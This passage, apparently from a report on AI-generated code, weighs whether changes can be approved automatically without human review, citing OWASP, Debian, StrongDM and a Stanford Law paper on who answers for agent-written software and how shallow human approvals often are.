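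How much harm a failure would do matters as much as how likely it is. Automatic approval is easiest to justify when a failure would be obvious and quick to undo. Assembled excludes authentication and billing from automatic approval partly for this reason. Security flaws can stay hidden until an attacker uses them, which helps explain OWASP's caution. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* also points out that many developers let agents run commands with the developer's full permissions and little oversight. StrongDM's team builds security infrastructure, so it can't argue that its stakes are low and has to rely on the quality of its scenarios to make its case.

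The dispute about responsibility would remain even if AI reviewers found every bug that people do. OWASP and Debian want a person to answer for each change. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach inverts the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that existing regulation is not ready for it. The people who write the specifications and scenarios could still take responsibility for the result. But if nobody has read the code, they may struggle to explain a failure or be confident that a repair is safe.

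Requiring human review doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the code either. At the company with the doubling target, people approved about half of all pull requests without writing a comment. Some of them may have read the code carefully, but an organisation that requires only an approval can't tell which ones did.
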